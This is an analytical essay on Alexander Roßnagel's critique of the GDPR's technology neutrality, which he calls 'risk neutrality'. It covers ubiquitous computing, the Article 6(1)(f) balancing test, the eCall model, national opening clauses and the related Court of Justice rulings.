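# Alexander Roßnagel's critique of the GDPR's technology neutrality

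## Before the GDPR: Roßnagel's account of technology and data protection law

Alexander Roßnagel is a German professor of public law who has argued since at least 2004 that the basic rules of data protection law fit an older kind of computing than the one now entering everyday life. He mainly criticizes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. The GDPR aims to be technology-neutral, so its rules are meant not to depend on any particular technology. Roßnagel objects that it therefore treats uses of data alike even where their risks differ greatly. He published the two main parts of this argument in 2007 and 2009, before the European Commission presented its first draft of the GDPR in 2012.

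Roßnagel held a chair in public law at the University of Kassel, with an emphasis on environmental and technology law. While there, he wrote *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum öffentlichen Fachgespräch zur Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2016), a statement for a committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag. He also headed provet, a research group whose name stands for "constitutionally compatible technology design", and was the spokesman of Forum Privatheit, a research network on privacy. Lawyers at provet worked with engineers. For instance, *RFID als Technik des Ubiquitous Computing*, by Müller and Handy, examines radio tags from both the legal and the technical side. With Andreas Pfitzmann and Hansjürgen Garstka, Roßnagel wrote an expert opinion for the Federal Interior Ministry on modernising data protection law, which a Bundestag (2011) paper still cited years later. By August 2026 he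 also headed the HBDI, the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, according to its organisation chart.

### What data protection law requires

German data protection law rests on informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised this right in 1983, in a judgment on the national census. According to *Datenschutzrecht 2016* (Roßnagel, Geminn and colleagues, 2016), the court reasoned that automated processing can link any item of data with any other, so no item is trivial any more. Processing against a person's will therefore interferes with the right, and the state needs a statute to justify it. Constitutional rights do not bind companies directly, but the state must ensure that the law governing relations between private parties also protects those rights.

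Several principles follow, and both German and EU law contain them. The first is that nobody may process personal data without a legal basis, which is either a statute that permits the processing or the consent of the person concerned. Consent counts only if the person gives it freely and knows what it covers. Statutes typically permit processing that a contract requires. They also permit processing for the legitimate interests of the controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process the data), unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh them.

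Purpose limitation requires the controller to choose a purpose before collecting data and to seek separate permission for any other purpose. Necessity then limits the controller to the data needed for that purpose. If fewer data would serve it equally well, the controller may not use the rest. Data minimisation applies earlier, to the choice of the purpose itself. Roßnagel and his co-authors give the example of a flat-rate tariff, which spares a provider from recording each use as it would have to if it charged by use.

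Transparency means that the controller should collect data from the person concerned where possible and explain beforehand what will happen to the data. The person can then ask to see the data, have errors corrected, and have the data deleted if the controller is not, or is no longer, allowed to process them. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2015), a German political foundation, lists these rights and the controller's duty to secure data against misuse in a short paper for consumers.

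These principles depend on one another. Necessity can be judged only against the purpose of the data processing, so a vague purpose sets a weak limit. Consent means little without information, and a right of access helps only people who know whom to ask.

### Directive and regulation

Until 2018 the EU's main law on data protection was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive binds the member states to a result but lets them choose the form and means, so each parliament has to pass its own law. A regulation applies directly to everyone in every member state, much as a national statute does.

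Alongside its Federal Data Protection Act, Germany had thousands of provisions for particular fields, which took precedence where they were more specific. The act itself contained separate rules on video surveillance, credit scoring and market research. German companies and courts therefore seldom had to work from the Directive's broad wording alone, because the national legislator had already spelled out much of what it meant in a given field.

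This is why the choice of instrument matters so much to Roßnagel's critique. His essay *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018) calls it a decisive difference whether a list of abstract permissions sets a goal for national laws or applies directly in their place. Wording that is harmless in a directive can therefore be a problem in a regulation. He also acknowledges that member states turned the Directive into quite different levels of protection, and that some, such as Ireland, used a low level to attract business.

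### Three stages of data processing

The 2018 essay also gives a short history of data processing in three stages, drawing on older ideas. For the third stage, it cites Roßnagel's 2007 study *Datenschutz in einem informatisierten Alltag* ("data protection in a computerised everyday life"). His 2004 essay *Datenschutz 2015* had already placed data protection "in a world of ubiquitous computing", which its title dated to 2015.

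The first stage is the computing centre of the 1960s and 1970s. People filled in forms, and clerks typed the contents into a machine. The data covered a small part of life. People who had supplied their own data generally knew who was processing what, as long as the data was used only for its original purpose. Legislators developed the principles described above for this setting. Personal computers increased the risks from the 1980s on but, in Roßnagel's view, did not change the nature of those risks.

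In the second stage, that of the worldwide network, nearly every activity has an online counterpart. Each act online leaves a trace that others can analyse, and the person concerned can no longer control the collection or spread of the data. German legislators responded in the 1990s with special data protection laws for internet services, which tightened the rules on transparency, purpose and necessity and introduced data minimisation and data protection through technology. These laws applied only within Germany. People could still go offline, at least in principle, although Roßnagel concedes that for many this was not realistic.

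In the third stage, computing moves into the physical world. *Ubiquitous Computing* (Friedewald, Raabe and colleagues, 2009), a report for the Bundestag's technology assessment office, describes information technology that can pervade all everyday objects through countless tiny, more or less invisible processors that communicate by radio. Cars, homes, medical devices and robots then collect data through sensors and learn from that data. This processing may cover every area of life completely. Roßnagel argues that people can no longer escape it by disconnecting, because they would have to leave the physical world.

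All three stages exist side by side, and Roßnagel sees different unsolved problems in each. In the first, the problems are mostly enforcement and uneven national laws. In the second, the problem is the power of global platforms that people cannot easily do without. He says the law needs new concepts of protection only for the third.

Roßnagel's history oversimplifies the first stage. In 1983, well within that stage, the Constitutional Court warned of a society whose citizens could no longer know who knew what about them. Control over data was therefore already in doubt when computers stood in computing centres. Roßnagel's contrast between the stages still holds under his conditions (own data, original purpose), but only for people whose data met them. His claim that the third stage has no exit also needs support, since people do buy these devices. Roßnagel and colleagues offer some support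 in the case of connected cars. They expect that once networked cars are safer, driving an unconnected one will come to seem irresponsible, and that insurers may add to the pressure through their terms and premiums. This is a forecast about social pressure, and it is more plausible for cars than for smart speakers.

### The principles in a home that remembers

The 2016 book describes a research project for people with dementia, led by Chemnitz University of Technology. A three-dimensional sensor system in the home records and analyses the resident's day, and reminds them when it detects that they have left something undone, such as taking tablets. Suppose such a system grows into a general household assistant that is supplied by several companies, learns its users' habits and helps them remember things. This case shows what Roßnagel thinks happens to each principle.

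Transparency is the first principle to fail, because the assistant is supposed to work unnoticed in the background, while the law would require the controller to announce each collection of data. Roßnagel and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody would accept hundreds of notices a day during ordinary chores, and in 2018 Roßnagel wrote of thousands. Neither number comes from a measurement, but the argument would hold with far fewer notices, because people who receive too many stop reading them. Many household objects also have no screen to show a notice. It is often unclear at the time of collection whether a sensor reading relates to a particular person. The link may arise only later, when someone combines the reading with other data, and by then the time for telling the person has passed.

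A right of access does not solve this problem. The resident who asks for the data may get sensor readings that mean nothing outside the application, or too much data to make sense of. The book cites Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who received more than 1,200 pages when he asked Facebook for his data. In a network of sensors, the controller might even have to store everything it would otherwise discard, in case somebody asks for it.

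Consent is also difficult because there are so many processing operations and so many people involved. The resident, guests, tradespeople and delivery workers all come within range of the sensors. Requiring a separate agreement for every processing operation would overwhelm everyone involved. The authors expect consent to survive only as a general agreement to broadly worded purposes, which would give people very little control over the processing. When a service works like infrastructure, with the same features for everyone, users can only accept it as it is or go without it.

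Purpose limitation conflicts with how the service works. An assistant that extends its user's senses must take in the surroundings before anyone can decide what matters. To adapt to its user, it must also infer preferences from everyday behaviour. That means building a profile, which is one of the things purpose limitation is meant to prevent, but the user wants this profile. Banning all profiles would prevent the assistant from adapting to its user, and permitting all of them would allow harmful ones, so the law needs a way to distinguish harmful profiles from wanted ones that doesn't rely only on whether a profile exists.

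The necessity principle also sets no limit if people use the records of the objects around them to supplement their own memory. All the data are then necessary, and for a very long time, because nobody can know today what they will one day want to remember. A controller who keeps everything therefore complies with the principle, and stricter enforcement would not change that.

Data minimisation is also hard to apply, since cameras and microphones capture people directly and often cannot work without revealing who they are. Even data that look harmless can disclose a good deal about people. The book cites a 2012 experiment by Greveler, Justus and Löhr, which showed that electricity meters read at short intervals can reveal which television programme a household is watching.

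In the journal article *Datenschutz in der Welt allgegenwärtigen Rechnens*, Roßnagel (2007) concluded from such cases that ubiquitous computing causes a fundamental problem with the concept of data protection law as well as a problem of enforcement. He called informational self-determination indispensable even in a world of ubiquitous computing, but wanted a different set of instruments to protect it. A working group of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had a similar worry about sensor networks but a milder diagnosis. It expected them to push the data protection principles to their limits unless someone found adequate means of guaranteeing compliance, which suggests that the principles could stay if the tools improved.

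The dementia project gives ENISA's view some support. Its designers meant to protect the residents' privacy by keeping the data inside the system in the home. This limits who can use the data and requires no notice, though it doesn't settle how long to keep the data or what to tell a visitor. Roßnagel would be unlikely to object, since provet's purpose was to build legal requirements into technology. But the project suggests that "the principles fail" is too broad, because the failure lies in applying them through notices, forms and purposes fixed in advance.

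Roßnagel and colleagues make a narrower criticism than the slogan suggests. They consider the existing law largely adequate where the situation is clear, two or three parties are involved and the purposes are limited. Simple home devices with little or no networking pose manageable problems. The law's principles should also still work where someone forces the technology on people. The hard cases are those in which people want a service that needs their data, because a law that relies on individuals to resist can then do little to protect them.

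### Sound and unsound neutrality

If new technology can make old principles ineffective, it matters how closely the law follows technology. Roßnagel discussed this in a 2009 essay on the possibilities and limits of technology-neutral regulation, which he cited in several later works restating his position. The 2016 and 2018 restatements draw the same main distinction. He considers neutrality sound when it keeps the law from blocking further technical development. A rule written for one generation of devices will obstruct the next or fail to cover it, and legislators cannot amend statutes as fast as technology changes.

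Technology neutrality is unsound when it spares the legislator the work of dealing with a technology's particular risks. The 2018 version puts this in terms of democracy: the legislature has the mandate to weigh the interests at stake in a given use of technology and find a fitting solution, and it should not avoid the task by writing rules so general that they fit everything. *Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*, a set of lecture slides (Roßnagel 2016), puts the distinction most briefly: neutrality serves its purpose when it avoids tying a rule to one state of the art, but not when the rule ignores the specific risks to fundamental rights.

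He looks for rules between the two that address functions, typical purposes and risks. German law on smart electricity meters is a rough example. It listed the purposes for which companies could process meter data and restricted who could handle them, and such a rule can still work after the meter's design changes. The distinction is persuasive, but it gives no measure of how specific a rule should be. Even "meter data" can be too narrow a category for a new product, and Roßnagel and colleagues note that the metering rules help only while the data stay within the regulated area. Once an assistant combines them with data from the heating and the television, the general law applies again.

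The problem predates the GDPR. The Data Protection Directive also aimed at technology neutrality, but the 2016 book judges its provisions inflexible. German legislators were free to write specific rules and had written thousands, but they had done little about the third stage. The book finds special rules only for metering in the smart home, and only two for connected cars. One covers the diagnostic interface and the other, from an EU regulation, covers automatic emergency calls. Detailed provisions covered health data held by doctors and insurers, while data from a fitness band, often the same data, fell under the general rules. Nine years after Roßnagel's study, national legislators had passed hardly any of the rules he thought ubiquitous computing required.

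## 2016 to 2018: the charge that the GDPR is neutral towards risk

In February 2016, Roßnagel told the Bundestag's Digital Agenda committee that the EU's legislators had missed the chance to write into the GDPR the rules that national parliaments had not written. The EU institutions had agreed on the text two months earlier and would adopt it in April. He called the result disappointing because it carried on the concepts of the 1995 Directive and did not even try to address future challenges. *Die neue Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (Roßnagel and Nebel 2016), a policy paper for Forum Privatheit, repeated the charge. Roßnagel developed it further in an essay for the journal DuD the same year, and again in *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018).

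The argument has four premises:

1. Ubiquitous computing, big data and similar forms of processing each threaten fundamental rights in their own way, and far more seriously than ordinary record-keeping does.
2. A rule protects people from such a risk only if the legislator has dealt with that risk in the text.
3. The GDPR applies the same rules on permission, purpose and individual rights to all processing, and none of them deals with the risks specific to these forms.
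4. In the private sector these general rules replace more detailed national ones, and controllers and courts have to weigh the interests that a legislator should have weighed.

Roßnagel concludes that the GDPR fails to address the most important risks and lowers protection in Germany. He accepts technology neutrality as a way to keep the law applicable to new devices, but argues that in the GDPR it has become what he calls risk neutrality.

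The argument depends mostly on the second premise. To support it, Roßnagel counted 45 articles of substantive data protection law in the GDPR in 2016, against thousands of German provisions on the same problems. He states his assumption that the German provisions did not all result from a misunderstanding. That is reasonable, but a count of provisions measures only how much a parliament has regulated, and the German rules had barely covered the technologies he worries about.

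Five experts appeared at the committee's hearing on 24 February 2016, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 58. Sitzung* (2016). They included two German data protection commissioners and an Austrian specialist, whose written answers to the same nine questions can be compared directly with Roßnagel's.

### The technologies he names

Roßnagel's first case is ubiquitous computing. Its specific risk, as with the household assistant, is unnoticed recording that the data protection principles no longer limit. Such systems fall under the general rules on consent, purpose limitation and the balancing of interests. He says the GDPR loosened all three, which makes these systems easier to run, without adding matching safeguards.

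He is only partly right about consent. In *Antworten der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2016), Andrea Voßhoff, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, also listed among her few disappointments that consent does not normally have to be explicit. But the GDPR still requires a clear affirmative act, and Recital 32 rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes, so a visitor who silently walks past a sensor has not consented.

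One risk of big data is that companies reuse information collected for other purposes to learn more about people. Roßnagel adds a second, less obvious risk, that companies apply findings from some people's data to others. For example, a lender might find in its customers' data that people with a certain shopping pattern repay late, and then apply this finding to an applicant who never agreed to the analysis and whose data played no part in it. Purpose limitation does not help this applicant much, because the lender did not repurpose the applicant's own data to produce the finding.

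Roßnagel's complaint about purpose limitation itself is weaker. Roßnagel and Nebel object that the controller decides whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and that even an incompatible purpose is allowed if any of the GDPR's general permissions covers it. The first point is correct, at least until a court reviews the decision, but the second is doubtful. The Council, which represents the member states, had wanted to let controllers change the purpose on the basis of a legitimate interest, and Voßhoff welcomed the removal of this provision from the final text. The Austrian specialist Waltraut Kotschy thought that a company with an incompatible purpose would have to collect the data again. But Kotschy (2016), in *Fragen für das Fachgespräch „Europäische Datenschutzgrundverordnung“*, also expected the new criteria for compatible purposes to make big data easier than under some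 national laws, which supports part of Roßnagel's complaint.

In cloud computing, personal data pass to a provider, and often to its subcontractors, so the controller loses control over the data. Article 28 (Article 26 in the draft that Roßnagel cited) assumes that a controller instructs its processor and checks the work. A small firm cannot do that with a global cloud provider. Roßnagel wanted a special rule under which regular certification of the provider could replace the customer's own instructions and inspections, with the main criteria set out in the GDPR. Article 28(5) adopts part of this idea by allowing certification to count as evidence that a provider offers sufficient guarantees. But the contract must still give the customer a right to audit, which few customers can use in practice.

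Some services take users' data instead of money. Their providers build comprehensive profiles of users and other people, and store them for future use in advertising and for other purposes. Article 22 (draft Article 20) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects but, as Roßnagel points out, does not cover the creation of profiles. The other experts largely agreed. Voßhoff regretted that the legislators had failed to regulate the creation and storage of profiles, and Kotschy saw no really new rules on when profiling or big data is permissible. Dagmar Hartge, the commissioner for Brandenburg, supported the GDPR overall but, in *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zur „EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung“* (2016), criticised the profiling article for setting no clear limits.

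However, Roßnagel goes too far when he says that the GDPR contains no specific safeguard here. Article 21 lets people object at any time to direct marketing and the profiling connected with it, and the controller must then stop, but this helps only those who object. The EU's Court of Justice has also since widened Article 22. In December 2023 it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

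In 2018 Roßnagel added artificial intelligence and self-learning systems to the list. He treated them as part of ubiquitous computing rather than analysing them separately, so at this stage his case about AI rested on what he had already said about sensors and purpose limitation.

### The baker and the platform

Roßnagel's best-known example is the baker round the corner, whose customer list falls under the same rules as these far riskier forms of processing. FIfF (2018), a German association of computing professionals, contrasted the baker with Facebook in its summary of his argument.

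The rule that matters most here is Article 6(1)(f). It permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned override it. Suppose the baker keeps customers' names, addresses and usual orders, and wants to post an offer of Christmas cake to the regulars. A platform wants to choose advertisements for its users from what they do on its own service and on other companies' websites. Both can invoke the same provision:

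| Step | Baker | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Advertising to customers, which Recital 47 accepts as a possible legitimate interest | Advertising that pays for a free service, under the same recital |
| Necessity | A name and an address are enough | The platform must explain why it needs activity from other websites |
| Balancing | Customers can expect an occasional offer, and the data reveal little | The profile covers much of a user's life online, including things the user never told the platform |

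The wording of Article 6(1)(f) does not distinguish cases by the number of people affected, the amount of data, the detail of a profile or the power of the company. Children are the only group it singles out. Differences between cases emerge when someone applies the necessity and balancing tests, and Recital 47 helps by referring to what people can reasonably expect.

In July 2023, in a dispute between Facebook's owner Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that Facebook users cannot reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that their interests override Meta's. The judges gave weight to the scale of the processing and the feeling of continuous surveillance it could create. An abstract provision thus stopped the kind of processing that Roßnagel thought it would allow, which counts against his second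 premise.

The judgment also bears out his warning that the Court would settle such questions only case by case, after years of litigation. It came five years after the GDPR began to apply and concerned one company's practices.

Roßnagel called Article 6(1)(f) an extremely broad permission that offers neither legal certainty nor protection of fundamental rights. He said it would replace separate German rules on advertising, credit agencies, market research and internet services. In those rules the legislator had already weighed the typical interests, so a company could read the result in the statute. He thought it much worse that the same open test would be the only standard for new internet businesses that make their money from their customers' data. He also thought the permission had been loosened further, since the interests of any third party now suffice. This does widen the permission,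 but only slightly, because the Directive had already recognised the interests of third parties who receive the data.

His fellow experts were less alarmed. Voßhoff pointed out that the provision had been part of European law for over 20 years, and left it to authorities and courts to make it more precise. That is a weak answer to Roßnagel, who objects that no statute will now do so. Kotschy read the provision more strictly. If a person objects to the processing, the controller must show compelling grounds that outweigh that person's interests, so she argued that the controller's interest must outweigh the person's from the start. Austria had applied such a test for 15 years, and she thought this reading would remove most of the provision's danger. The text does not quite support her, since it permits processing unless the person's interests override the controller's, and therefore permits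 it when the two weigh the same.

### Where the GDPR does distinguish between risks

According to Recital 15, the GDPR is technology-neutral so that people cannot get round its protection by using a different technique. This reason weighs against long lists of regulated technologies, because a company whose product fell just outside the list would escape regulation. But the recital requires only that the law cover every technique, not that it apply the same rules to every risk, so Roßnagel can accept it and keep his objection.

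Several articles distinguish between risks. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, data on political opinions and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies. If the baker notes down a customer's coeliac disease, Article 9 covers that note. It also covers biometric data, but only where someone processes them to identify a person uniquely. Permission here depends partly on a technical function and its typical purpose, which is close to the drafting Roßnagel asks for. His claim that no provision addresses such risks is therefore too broad, though it holds for sensors in the home, big data and the building of profiles.

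Articles 25 and 32 require technical and organisational measures that fit the risk, the first for data protection by design and the second for security. Article 35 requires controllers to assess the consequences of processing beforehand if it is likely to create a high risk, in particular if it uses new technologies. Its examples include large-scale monitoring of public places and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to serious decisions. Hartge relied on this article to defend the GDPR, arguing that new forms of processing often carry a high risk and cannot avoid a thorough check.

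Roßnagel has two replies. He says that the GDPR's risk-based approach merely reduces certain duties of controllers according to risk, so only a fraction of controllers have to fulfil those duties at all. This is accurate for impact assessments and for appointing data protection officers, which the GDPR requires only of some controllers. It is less accurate for security, where every controller has a duty and a hospital must do more than a baker. He also argues, with Nebel, that authorities will find it hard to punish a controller's poor choice of design measures, because the controller alone weighs up which measures are appropriate and the requirements are so abstract.

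All three articles also govern only how carefully a controller must proceed, while the permissions in Article 6 stay the same for everyone. A company can assess its risks, encrypt its data and still build the profile. Kotschy, who was rather in favour of the risk-based approach, worried instead that the GDPR was too vague about what makes a risk high or low, so that small firms would spend a good deal of effort finding out whether an exemption covered them.

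### Drafting by function: the eCall model

In the 2018 essay, Roßnagel presents Article 6 of the 2015 eCall Regulation as a model for the function-based rules he wants. The regulation requires new types of car to carry a system that calls the emergency services after a serious crash.

Such a system has to know where the car is, so it could easily become a tracking device. Article 6 addresses this risk by limiting the use of the data to handling the emergency and requiring their deletion afterwards. Manufacturers must ensure that nobody can track the car through the system in normal operation. The system must continuously erase its memory and may keep only the last three locations, as far as it needs them to establish the car's position and direction. No data may leave the system before an emergency call. These rules would work with any kind of sensor or radio network. They also bind the manufacturer,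 whereas Article 25 of the GDPR addresses only the controller who uses the technology, a gap that Roßnagel criticises.

The eCall model shows that EU law can be specific without freezing a design, but it is less clear how far the model extends. An emergency call has one purpose, which the legislator can state in a sentence, whereas a household assistant has many, and its maker will add more. Big data analysis often begins before anyone knows what it will find. For such technologies, a legislator could still prohibit particular uses or limit storage, but could hardly copy the eCall rules. The eCall Regulation also refers to technical standards, which the Commission had to update in 2024 for newer mobile networks. The rules on purpose and tracking do not depend on those networks, which supports Roßnagel's preference for regulating functions over technical details.

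His second model was the draft ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law. He cited Articles 6, 8 and 16, which covered the use of communications data, the protection of phones and other devices, and advertising messages. The Commission had proposed the regulation in January 2017 and wanted it to apply from May 2018, together with the GDPR. Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The failure shows a drawback of specific rules, though not that these were badly drafted. Each specific rule gives the affected industry and the member states something definite to fight over.

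### The defence of neutral law

Kotschy made the best case for abstraction at the 2016 hearing. She wrote that data protection touches every area of life, so a general framework has to be fairly abstract and needs special rules to make it workable. In her view, the EU did not have time to draft detailed rules for all the important fields. She agreed with Roßnagel that such rules are indispensable, and disagreed with him mainly about whether they belonged in the GDPR. She had little faith in industry codes of conduct, a common substitute, because in her experience they had rarely contained anything concrete. Hartge explained that the articles on design and security lack detail so that they stay technology-neutral, and she expected later rules to supply it.

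Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green politician who had steered the GDPR through the European Parliament, defended it on other grounds. In *FIfF-Konferenz 2016*, he told an audience of computing professionals that it was a compromise between 28 states and that its great value was giving the whole internal market a single set of rules. Officials answered Roßnagel in much the same way at a conference in Berlin in November 2017. Martin and Karaboga report in *Datenschutz zwischen regulatorischer Reform und soziotechnischer Revolution* that Paul Nemitz of the Commission reminded him that law in a democracy always comes from compromise. Achim Klabunde, from the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor, found the result quite satisfactory given the massive lobbying. These are good reasons to be content with the GDPR as a political achievement, but they leave open whether its text deals with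 the risks that Roßnagel named.

Legal scholars had already debated whether law should be technology-neutral. Mireille Hildebrandt and Laura Tielemans argued in 2013 that neutral law sometimes needs technology-specific rules, because a particular design can threaten the substance of a fundamental right and the law must then compensate. The American lawyer Paul Ohm defended specific surveillance statutes in 2010 partly because they go out of date, which forces legislators to revisit the subject. Both arguments support Roßnagel's critique, but Ohm's works only if legislators do update the law. The EU's legislators tried for eight years to pass the ePrivacy draft and failed. Until they succeed, an abstract rule at least gives courts something to apply to unforeseen technology.

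### What Roßnagel praised

Roßnagel welcomed the GDPR's wider territorial scope from the start. Under Article 3, the regulation also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. This puts European and foreign providers on an equal footing and makes it easier for people to use their rights. He would have extended the scope to all processing of data about people in the EU, whatever its purpose, because the two conditions will cause disputes about which processing they cover.

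He also counted as new the right to data portability, which lets people move data they have provided to one service over to another. He called data protection by design innovative, even though it does not address manufacturers. He also considered impact assessments innovative, but hoped they would not become a formality.

Roßnagel saw enforcement as the GDPR's real innovation. Authorities can now prohibit unlawful processing directly and impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Individuals, and associations acting for them, can complain to an authority and take both the authority and the controller to court. Roßnagel and Nebel thought the fines were high enough to influence even global companies, provided the authorities made full use of them. In 2018 Roßnagel added that the authorities still lacked the staff and money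 for their new tasks.

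## 2012 to 2023: how Union and national law share the work

If the GDPR has no rules for specific risks, either the EU or the member states have to write them. Roßnagel bases his view of how they divide this work on his claim that the GDPR is far too simple for its task. In his 2018 essay *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, he again compares the GDPR with the thousands of German provisions, now counting 50 articles in it instead of 45. Anyone who regulates data protection, he writes, changes every area of society, from archives to newspaper publishing. He thinks a few general rules cannot replace so many detailed ones without leaving large gaps where nobody can be sure what the law requires.

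Germany lost less than the comparison suggests. Roßnagel himself notes that the most detailed German rules concern public bodies, and the GDPR lets member states keep most of those. He also reports that Germany did not abolish any data protection acts when it adapted its law to the GDPR. The 50 articles replaced detailed German rules mainly in the private sector.

### The struggle over who fills the gaps

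Roßnagel attributes the GDPR's gaps to a power struggle. The Commission's draft of 25 January 2012 was a regulation, which would have largely excluded national parliaments from data protection law. Many of its provisions were vague, and the Commission reserved the right to fill them in. The draft gave the Commission 26 powers to adopt delegated acts, which supplement a law after its adoption, and 23 powers to adopt implementing acts, which settle how to apply it. The Commission would also have made the final decision when supervisory authorities disagreed. Roßnagel calls this an attack on democracy and the separation of powers in the Union.

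The European Parliament accepted a regulation but left the Commission only ten powers. It tried to put more detail into the text and added some openings for national law. The Council left the Commission nine powers, all on minor matters, and deleted much of Parliament's detail. It gave the member states, instead of the Commission, the task of filling gaps in the draft. Two powers for delegated acts (on standard icons and on certification) and seven for implementing acts survived the final negotiations between the institutions.

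Martin Selmayr, later the Commission's Secretary-General, gave a different account in a 2017 commentary with Eugen Ehmann. According to Roßnagel, they presented the Commission's demands as a brilliant feint to lure the member states into the decisions they eventually took. Roßnagel treats this as a story told after the strategy had failed. Either way, the provisions stayed abstract after the Commission lost most of its powers to make them concrete.

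One of the lost powers, in Article 6(5) of the 2012 draft, bears directly on Roßnagel's main complaint. It would have let the Commission specify how to balance interests for different sectors and kinds of processing. The final text gives this task to neither the Commission nor the member states. Roßnagel welcomed the cut in the Commission's powers because he wants elected legislators to make such choices. His position is consistent, but the cut also removed the quickest way to get separate rules for the baker and the platform.

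### Seventy opening clauses

Roßnagel considers the GDPR's opening clauses, which let member states keep or make their own rules, the most important result of the struggle. He counts 70 of them, while Kotschy counted about 50 provisions that delegate legislation to the member states. The clauses differ so much in scope that the exact number matters little. The widest, Article 6(2) and (3), covers almost all processing by public bodies, as well as processing by companies that are legally obliged to process data or that perform a task in the public interest. Article 88 lets member states make their own rules on employee data. Other clauses deal with narrower questions, such as which companies must appoint a data protection officer.

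Roßnagel compares the result to a Swiss cheese, noticed mainly for its holes, and says each country will fill these holes differently. Voßhoff agreed that public-sector rules would still vary between countries but expected much more uniformity in the private sector, where national legislators have little room to legislate.

Kotschy saw a way around this limit. Article 6(1)(c) permits processing that a legal obligation requires, and member states may still impose such obligations on companies. She concluded that member states could keep special rules on consumer credit, insurance contracts and direct marketing. Her argument works for a statute that requires a bank to check certain data before it lends. It is much less convincing for a statute meant to stop a company from using data for advertising, because the company can rely on the balancing of interests instead.

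### When a national rule survives

The EU cannot repeal a German statute, so Roßnagel's 2016 Universität Kassel statement starts from primacy of application. Under this principle, a German provision that contradicts the GDPR stays in force, but authorities and courts may not apply it where the two conflict. Data protection is also a shared competence, so member states may legislate where the Union has not. Under a protocol to the Lisbon Treaty, an EU act removes this power only for the matters it governs.

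From this he derives a test, which one can set out as four questions:

1. Does the GDPR provision impose a clear and unconditional obligation that needs no further measure? If not, it has no primacy, and the national rule can apply.
2. If it does, does the national rule contradict it? A difference in wording is not enough. A rule that makes a vague term precise, or completes an unfinished provision without defeating its aim, can still apply.
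3. If the two rules differ in substance, does an opening clause allow the difference?
4. If no clause does so expressly, does the GDPR leave an implicit gap? A national rule may fill it where authorities and courts could not otherwise carry out the GDPR's provision.

Roßnagel's example for the second question is the right to learn how an automated decision works. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the "logic involved". Section 34 of the old Federal Data Protection Act entitled them to learn how a company had calculated a probability value about them, such as a credit score. If a bank refuses a loan because of a low score, the GDPR gives the applicant a right to an explanation but does not specify what it must contain. The German rule specifies this for scores, so Roßnagel reads it as a clarification that can apply alongside Article 15.

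The example is plausible, but it shows how hard it can be to tell clarifying from adding. The old section 34 also bound credit agencies that calculated scores for others. Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions, and for years it was unclear whether an agency that only supplies a score makes one. If it did not, the German rule gave people a right against the agency that the GDPR did not give them. German courts never had to settle this question for the old rule, because the new act of 2018 did not carry the rule over.

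His example of an implicit gap is weaker. He says automated decisions are allowed only if the member state has laid down suitable safeguards. Under the final Article 22, a company may also rely on explicit consent or the needs of a contract, and must then provide the safeguards itself. National law matters only for one other exception, where the article refers to it expressly.

Even a permissible national rule may not simply copy the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this ban in the 1970s. If a German statute repeated a GDPR provision, readers could not tell that it was EU law. They would not know whether to measure it against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights or the German constitution, or which court had the final say. Roßnagel would have preferred one text that combined the GDPR with the remaining German rules, but the ban prevents this. As a limited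 exception, Recital 8 allows member states to incorporate parts of the GDPR where they need them to make their own rules coherent and understandable.

### What the Court of Justice allows

The CJEU had limited national rules on the balancing of interests before the GDPR. In *ASNEF and FECEMD* (2011), two Spanish trade associations, one for lenders and one for online and direct marketing, challenged a government decree. The decree let companies process data without consent for a legitimate interest only if the data came from public sources, such as telephone directories or newspapers, a condition that the Data Protection Directive did not contain.

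The judges held that the Directive's list of legal grounds was exhaustive. Member states could clarify a ground but could not add requirements that changed its scope. They could issue guidelines for balancing interests, and a court could treat the use of non-public data as a more serious interference. But member states could not fix the result for a whole category of data without allowing for a different result in a particular case. The Court also held that companies could rely on the Directive's balancing test directly in national courts.

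Five years later, the CJEU ruled against a German law on the same point in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer wanted to stop federal websites from storing his IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet, after each visit. The authorities said they needed the addresses to defend the sites against attacks. Section 15 of the German Telemedia Act allowed providers to use such data only to make the service available and to bill for it. Most German scholars thought this required providers to delete the data after the visit unless they needed it for billing. The Court held that the section, read this way, was incompatible with EU law because it left no room to weigh the security of the websites against the user's interests.

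These two judgments weaken Roßnagel's contrast between a directive that member states fill in and a regulation that displaces their rules. In February 2016, he listed section 15 among the detailed German provisions that the GDPR would replace. Eight months later, the Court found that the strict version of this provision was incompatible with the Directive, which means Germany had never been entitled to provide some of the protection that Roßnagel expected it to lose.

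Article 5 of the Directive told member states to specify the conditions for lawful processing, and the Court derived their power to issue guidelines from it. The GDPR, however, has no such provision for the balancing of interests. Roßnagel noted that Article 6(2) lets member states add specific rules only for the grounds of legal obligation and public task, and he inferred that the legislators had left the balancing to controllers. His general rule that national law may make vague terms precise therefore does not help with the balancing of interests, the vaguest and most important of those terms.

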